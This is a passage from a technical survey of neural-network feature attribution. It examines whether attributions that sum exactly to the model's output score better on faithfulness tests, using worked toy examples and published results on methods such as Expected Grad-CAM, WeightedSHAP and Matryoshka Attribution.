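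Validity excludes shares that come from arbitrary baselines, such as zero vectors or random words. Validity can't be guaranteed for most existing models, so Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet it. The model learns by reconstructing texts in which a mask token replaces some of the words. It therefore learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position", so the mask can be used as the baseline for removing a word.

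The model also has a layer that represents human-readable concepts, such as a topic or a tone. The score of each possible next token is a sum of contributions from these concepts plus a remainder:

$$\ell = \sum_c \phi_c + \rho.$$

This step is linear, so a concept's contribution equals the effect of removing it at this step, as in the linear credit score, and agreement holds with $\xi = 0$. The remainder $\rho$ keeps the sum exact even when the concepts don't account for the whole prediction. The coverage condition also requires the concepts to account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, which guards against a model that puts everything into the remainder.

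None of this extends to the input words. Madsen and colleagues define a word's share as the change in output when the mask replaces it, which is its leave-one-out effect. Each share therefore matches the effect of removing that word alone, but the sum of two shares can still differ from the effect of removing both words, as with the two saturated features. Training on masked texts makes the model's responses to masking more meaningful but doesn't make them additive.

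### Keeping only linearity

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, take the opposite approach and drop axioms. They first show that completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, which they call sensitivity, tie an attribution to the gradient. For a smooth model and any point $x_0$,

$$a(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + a(x, R),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $R$ is what remains of $f$ after subtracting its linear approximation at $x_0$. They conclude that all such methods resemble gradient × input, and that the axioms are too restrictive.

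The conclusion depends on the remainder being small, and it need not be. For $x_1 x_2^2$ at $(1, 1)$, with $x_0$ at the input, the first term is $(1, 2)$. Integrated gradients gives $(1/3, 2/3)$, so the remainder's attribution is $(-2/3, -4/3)$, twice as large as the shares. Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the remainder by also assuming that models with nearly the same outputs get nearly the same attributions. Integrated gradients doesn't satisfy this assumption. The function $\varepsilon \sin(k(x_1 - x_2))$ stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, but from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ its integrated gradients are $\varepsilon k$ and $-\varepsilon k$, which sum to zero but grow without limit as $k$ increases.

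In place of the axioms, Taimeskhanov and Garreau start with the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. One first decides what share each feature should get for such a model. Sums of boxes can approximate any continuous function, so linearity and a continuity condition determine the shares for all other models. The result is always an integral of the model's output,

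$$a_j(x, f) = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{j,x}(y),$$

where the measure $\mu_{j,x}$ says how much weight each input $y$ has in the share of feature $j$. The choice of attribution method thus becomes a choice of measures.

In their example with two features between 0 and 1, each share is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies uniformly. For $f = x_1$ at $(1, 1)$, the shares are 1 and 1/2. They don't sum to the output of 1, and $x_2$ gets credit although the output doesn't depend on it. Subtracting the average output of 1/2 from each share gives 1/2 and 0, so $x_2$ no longer gets credit. The adjusted shares are still integrals of the required form, so the framework permits both versions.

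The framework doesn't forbid completeness either. Shapley values with a single baseline fit it, since they are weighted sums of a few outputs. An attribution is complete when its measures add up to a weight of 1 at the input and −1 at the baseline. Without that condition, linearity and continuity rule out very little. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also try to choose the measures by maximising an evaluation score, but this requires knowing which features are important, and they work it out in detail only for linear models.

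### Exact and approximate requirements

| Proposal | Exact or approximate | Together with completeness | Changes it brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n | Exact for all $n$ only if the features' effects add up | Is completeness if $n$ covers all features; often conflicts with it otherwise | Resetting every set of $n$ features |
| Infidelity | An error to minimise | Zero error means completeness for the single change to the baseline; not guaranteed for others | Any distribution the user specifies |
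| Soft local completeness | Approximate | The sum may miss the total | Random patches of the image replaced by black |
| Conflict sensitivity | A setting, not a requirement | Compatible, if the constants get a score | Cancelled effects at each neuron |
| Local qualitative faithfulness | Exact | Conflicts for some models | Small changes to one feature |
| Local quantitative faithfulness | Exact, but only for the gradient | Conflicts for most nonlinear models | Arbitrarily small changes in any direction |
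| Agreement and validity | Within a tolerance; exact for concepts in an additive layer | Exact for concepts plus a remainder; not guaranteed for words | Masks and concept edits that training covered |
| First principles | Linearity and continuity are exact | Optional | The inputs to which each feature's measure gives weight |

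## Do attributions that sum exactly do better in tests of faithfulness?

Researchers usually compare attribution methods by hiding parts of the input in order of importance and recording how the output changes. Complete methods do well in some of these comparisons and badly in others. When a complete method does better, the exact sum may not be the reason, because the methods usually differ in other ways, such as their baseline or smoothing.

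### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose a model scores how favourable a film review is. It gives 10 points if the review contains "superb" or "brilliant" (or both), and 4 more if it contains "funny". A review with all three words scores 14, and an empty one scores 0.

A deletion test removes the word with the largest share, records the output, and repeats with the next word until none are left. If the ranking is good, the output falls early, so a small area under the curve counts as success. An insertion test starts from the empty review and adds the words in the same order, so the output should rise early and a large area is better.

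| Shares of "superb", "brilliant", "funny" | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 4), the Shapley values | 14, 14, 4, 0 | 8.3 | 0, 10, 10, 14 | 9.0 |
| (4, 3, 7) | 14, 10, 10, 0 | 9.0 | 0, 4, 14, 14 | 8.3 |
| (7, 2, 5) | 14, 14, 10, 0 | 10.3 | 0, 10, 14, 14 | 10.3 |

All three attributions sum to 14, yet their scores differ. The last one scores best on insertion and worst on deletion. It does well on insertion because it puts "brilliant" last, when adding the word no longer changes the output. A method that satisfies the symmetry axiom can't produce this order, since "superb" and "brilliant" are interchangeable and must get equal shares. Requiring symmetry can therefore lower a method's insertion score, whereas completeness allows any order.

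### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Tests on text often look only at the $k$ highest-ranked words. Comprehensiveness is how much the output drops without those words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it drops with only those words, so lower is better. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes the two measures as a formal version of earlier erasure tests, which checked whether the decision changed.

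| Words selected | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0 | 4 |
| "funny" | 4 | 10 |
| "superb", "brilliant" | 10 | 4 |
| "funny", "superb" | 4 | 0 |

The first and third rows follow the Shapley ranking, and the other two follow the ranking that puts "funny" first. With one word, the ranking that starts with "funny" scores better on comprehensiveness, and the one that starts with "superb" scores better on sufficiency. With two words, both results reverse.

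### Removal with retraining

Removing words or covering parts of an image can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. A procedure called ROAR addresses this by removing the highest-ranked features from every example, training a new model on the altered data, and measuring how much accuracy falls compared with the original model. Because the new model has seen such inputs in training, their unfamiliarity no longer explains the fall.

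However, the new model may not use the same features as the old one. If "superb" and "brilliant" always occur together, removing "superb" from every review won't make the new model less accurate, because it can learn from "brilliant" instead. This holds even if the original model used only "superb". ROAR therefore measures whether the removed features carried information that the remaining features don't. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework, which covers only tests that keep the model fixed.

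### Which tests register the sum?

Like rescaling, adding a constant to every share can make an attribution complete without changing the order of the features. For example, the leave-one-out effects for the film review are $(0, 0, 4)$, and adding 10/3 to each gives $(3.33, 3.33, 7.33)$, which sums to 14. If a test ranks features by absolute size, adding a constant may change the order, but multiplying by a positive constant doesn't.

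| Test | What it uses | Can adding the same constant to every share change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion curves | The order | no |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | The top $k$ features | no |
| Removal with retraining | The top features in every example | no |
| Correlation over sets of a fixed size | Sums of shares, up to scale and a constant | no |
| Infidelity | The shares themselves | yes |
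| Sum compared with the output | Only the total | yes |

An exact sum can't by itself raise the score in the first four tests. It can help only if the procedure that produces it, such as integrating along a path, also orders the features better.

Montavon et al. and Ali et al. compared the sum of the attributions with the output. This is a useful check on propagation rules, but it is circular as a way to compare methods, because complete methods pass it automatically.

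Complete methods had mixed results in the tests reported earlier. Integrated gradients, for example, scored well below relevance propagation on BERT and, in the tests of SLOC, well below Grad-CAM, which isn't complete. Weiss Haddad and colleagues point out that several well-regarded incomplete methods do well on a range of measures and pass sanity checks. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes a different kind of test, which generates a feature that has no effect on the network and checks whether an attribution gives it credit. Like the benchmark with disconnected images, this tests the dummy axiom, and an exact sum doesn't help a method pass it.

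### Complete class activation maps

The most direct claim for completeness comes from Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, who call completeness "the key to faithfulness". A class activation map (CAM) shows which locations in a convolutional layer support a class. The layer produces several feature maps $A^k$, each a grid of activations. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight $w_k$, the average gradient of the class score over the map's locations, and then computes

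$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big).$$

When the class score has saturated, these gradients can be close to zero even for important feature maps. Expected Grad-CAM, the proposed replacement, changes only the weights, but it changes them in three ways:

- It takes gradients at random points between a baseline and the image, and multiplies them by a term for the difference between the two.
- It draws the baselines from a set of reference images instead of using one constant image.
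- It applies a smoothing kernel that it computes from random noise.

The figures below come from an earlier version of the work, *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024). They are results on networks from 2012 to 2015, and the insertion scores use 5,000 ImageNet images.

| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, AlexNet | Infidelity, VGG16 (lower is better) |
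|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 8.12 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 8.92 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 7.50 |
| HiRes-CAM | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 5.73 |
| Expected Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 4.99 |

Expected Grad-CAM has the best score in every column. On deletion it has almost no advantage, with 0.09 on VGG16, the same as Grad-CAM.

The preprint doesn't isolate the effect of the sum, because it tests the three changes only together. Integrated Grad-CAM offers a partial comparison. It combines Grad-CAM with integrated gradients, using a single constant baseline, and Buono and colleagues treat it as a special case of their own formula. If integrating the gradients explained the gain, most of the improvement should appear between Grad-CAM and Integrated Grad-CAM. On VGG16, however, insertion rises by only 0.01 in that step and by a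 further 0.04 with Expected Grad-CAM. Infidelity gets worse in the first step. The random baselines and the smoothing are therefore more likely explanations for most of the gain on VGG16, though these results can't separate their effects.

The final map generally isn't complete either, even if the contributions used to compute its weights add up exactly. Suppose two feature maps contribute 3 and −1 to a change of 2 in the class score, and their average activations are 2 and 1. Expected Grad-CAM uses the contributions, averaged over locations, as weights and multiplies them by the activations again. Before the ReLU, the final map sums to $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 5$. The ReLU then removes negative values, so the final sum is at least 5 instead of 2.

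Buono and colleagues also say that they prove completeness to be both necessary and sufficient for minimal infidelity, and that variants based on SmoothGrad are therefore suboptimal. In the preprint, the completeness condition reads

$$I^\top \Phi(f, x, I) = f(x) - f(x - I),$$

where $\Phi$ is an attribution that may differ for each perturbation $I$. The method then averages over perturbations. Completeness can thus hold for each perturbation without holding for the average, as in the study room, where the attribution with the lowest infidelity over random sets of objects wasn't complete.

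Infidelity also depends on the scale of a map. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, Buono and colleagues report infidelities of $4.7 \times 10^7$ for Expected Grad-CAM and $1{,}592 \times 10^7$ for Grad-CAM. If these are mean squared errors, the typical errors are about 6,900 and 126,000, while the class scores of such networks are usually in the tens. A map of all zeros would then have a far lower infidelity than either method, and the gap between the two would mostly reflect the smaller numbers in Expected Grad-CAM's maps.

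### Shapley values with unequal weights

*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) reports that giving up completeness makes Shapley-based attributions better, the opposite of what we would expect if completeness helped. Shapley values give equal weight to every position in which a feature can join. For the film review, the average contributions at each position are as follows:

| Word | Joining first | Joining second | Joining third | Shapley value |
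|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| "brilliant" | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| "funny" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 instead of a third each, the shares become 2, 2 and 4. They sum to 8, and "funny" moves to the top. This ranking matches the effects of removing each word, but not the effects of each word on its own.

Kwon and Zou identify simple settings in which the Shapley value gives a less influential feature the larger share. Their method learns from data how to weight the various contributions. On several real datasets, the features it ranked highest reproduced the model's predictions better than those ranked highest by the Shapley value.

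This 2022 result shows that an incomplete attribution can score better, but it doesn't show that dropping the sum requirement caused the improvement. The learned weights changed the order of the features, and one could rescale the new shares to the correct total without changing that order. The method can also choose equal weights, which give Shapley values, so if it selects weights by how well the top features reproduce predictions, it can't do worse than Shapley values on the data used for the selection.

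A cleaner comparison drops only the requirement that attributions sum exactly to the output. In the study room, this lowered the squared error of the least-squares fit. Removing a constraint can never make the best fit worse, so on any test that measures squared error over many subsets, the best attribution without this requirement is at least as good as the best one with it. An exact sum might still help when an estimator has only a few noisy samples, because it supplies one equation without error.

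### Learning the order directly

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, don't derive scores from axioms at all. They want to find the internal components of a language model, such as its attention heads, that matter most for a task. The method learns one score per component from pairs of contrasting inputs with different correct next words:

1. Draw a random number $k$ of components to keep.
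2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, so that components with higher scores keep more of their activity.
3. Replace the rest of each component's activity with its activity on the contrasting input.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model still prefers the correct word for the original input.

Because $k$ changes at every step, the scores produce a single order that should work for both small and large subsets. Each smaller subset is contained in the larger ones.

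Arora and colleagues show that a single step of plain gradient descent gives, in expectation, a centred version of integrated gradients, with all the scores shifted by a constant. Further training moves the scores away from that starting point. Only the order of the final scores matters, so they don't have to sum to any particular total. Arora and colleagues say that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to their method. The more important reason, in their view, is that the method optimises the user's task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended.

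The method leads the public ranking of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark includes 12 task-model combinations, with models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. In their own comparison, Arora and colleagues also found that the method did significantly better than integrated gradients, expected gradients, AttnLRP and several others.

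The score is the area under a curve that shows how strongly the kept components favour the correct word, relative to the full model. If every subset favoured the correct word exactly as strongly as the full model does, the score would be about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components often favour the correct word much more strongly than the full model does, presumably because the method leaves out components that work against that word. Arora and colleagues criticise the measure for having no upper limit, and add a second measure based on how often the model still favours the correct word. Their method also does well on the second measure.

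This is strong evidence that a method needn't be complete to find important components. It is weaker evidence about feature attribution, because the scores rank parts of a network over a whole dataset, not the input features of one prediction. The method also optimises the quantity that the benchmark measures, while integrated gradients doesn't. The gap may therefore come from that optimisation rather than from whether the scores sum to the output.

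### Does influence have to sum?

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, question the requirement itself. They distinguish attribution, the amount of the output that belongs to a feature, from influence, the sensitivity of the output to that feature. Their measure of influence is the average slope over a chosen distribution of inputs,

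$$\chi_i(f, P) = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\, P(x)\, dx.$$

Under one of its axioms, a feature's influence in a linear model is its coefficient. The influences for the credit score are therefore the weights 0.5, −3 and 2. Each is correct, but their sum is meaningless because they have different units.

Leino and colleagues add that even game theorists don't always insist on an exact sum. They cite Philip Straffin's analysis of two indices of voting power, of which only one is complete. A committee of three that decides by majority shows the difference. A member's vote is decisive when the other two disagree. If each of the others votes yes or no independently with probability 1/2, that happens half of the time, so each member's power is 1/2 and the sum is 3/2. Now suppose instead that all members share the same probability $p$ of voting yes, and that every value of $p$ is equally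 likely. The chance of being decisive becomes

$$\int_0^1 2p(1 - p)\, dp = \frac13,$$

and the three powers sum to 1. Each index is the correct probability under its own assumption about how the votes depend on each other. The sum of 3/2 isn't an error, because several members can be decisive in the same vote.

The same holds when leave-one-out effects sum to more than the output. This argument is not a reason to drop completeness when the purpose is to divide a total, and Leino and colleagues expect attribution and influence to have complementary uses.

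Their experiments don't settle which method works better or what difference the exact sum makes, because the comparison with integrated gradients removed pixels for one method and neurons for the other. The experiments do show that influence, an incomplete measure, can find useful neurons. When they used it to select neurons in one layer of VGG16 and switched off the rest of the layer, the reduced network recognised 71% of the images for the class "chainsaw", compared with 14% for the original network and 21% when they selected neurons by activation.

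### When the tests disagree

The studies above use different tests, so we can't simply count their results for and against completeness. Shanklin and colleagues describe a test of faithfulness by three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, what model response to count as favourable, and how to combine the responses into a score. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form and sort them into three groups.

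| What the test requires | Examples |
|---|---|
| The shares predict or track the changes in output | Infidelity, correlation over feature sets |
| Changing the selected features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, deletion curves |
| The selected features are enough to support the output | Sufficiency, insertion curves |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures test different claims about the model rather than measure the same thing imprecisely. More test images would therefore not make them agree. In the CAM results, HiRes-CAM and Smooth Grad-CAM++ both beat Grad-CAM on infidelity but lose to it on insertion with VGG16. Similarly, WeightedSHAP does well on the third requirement in the table because it reproduces predictions from the top features, but this is little evidence about the second.

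*Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) argues that deletion tests don't properly measure the faithfulness of explanations in terms of human-readable concepts, and proposes measuring the error over all classes instead of only the predicted one. Such a test could also expose relevance maps that barely change from class to class, which ordinary occlusion tests can miss.

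For Shanklin and colleagues, the choice of test has to come from the use of the explanation. Their case study is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling rejected applicants the reasons for a decision. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and then names the $k$ factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is the same as choosing the notice $N$ with the highest value of

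$$\mathrm{Corr}_D\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the log odds of default, $D$ is a random set of factors, and $x^{\setminus D}$ is the application with those factors set to their reference values. The correlation is high if the predicted risk falls most when $D$ contains many of the named factors.

By this measure, the factors with the largest Shapley values always score best, because the test draws $D$ with the Kernel SHAP weights. If the test replaced only one factor at a time, the factors with the largest leave-one-out effects would score best instead. In the film review, "superb" or "brilliant" would score best on the first version and "funny" on the second. The notices are partly meant to help applicants improve a later application, so a test for that purpose should use changes that applicants can actually make. Nothing suggests that these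 changes occur in the proportions of the Kernel SHAP weights.
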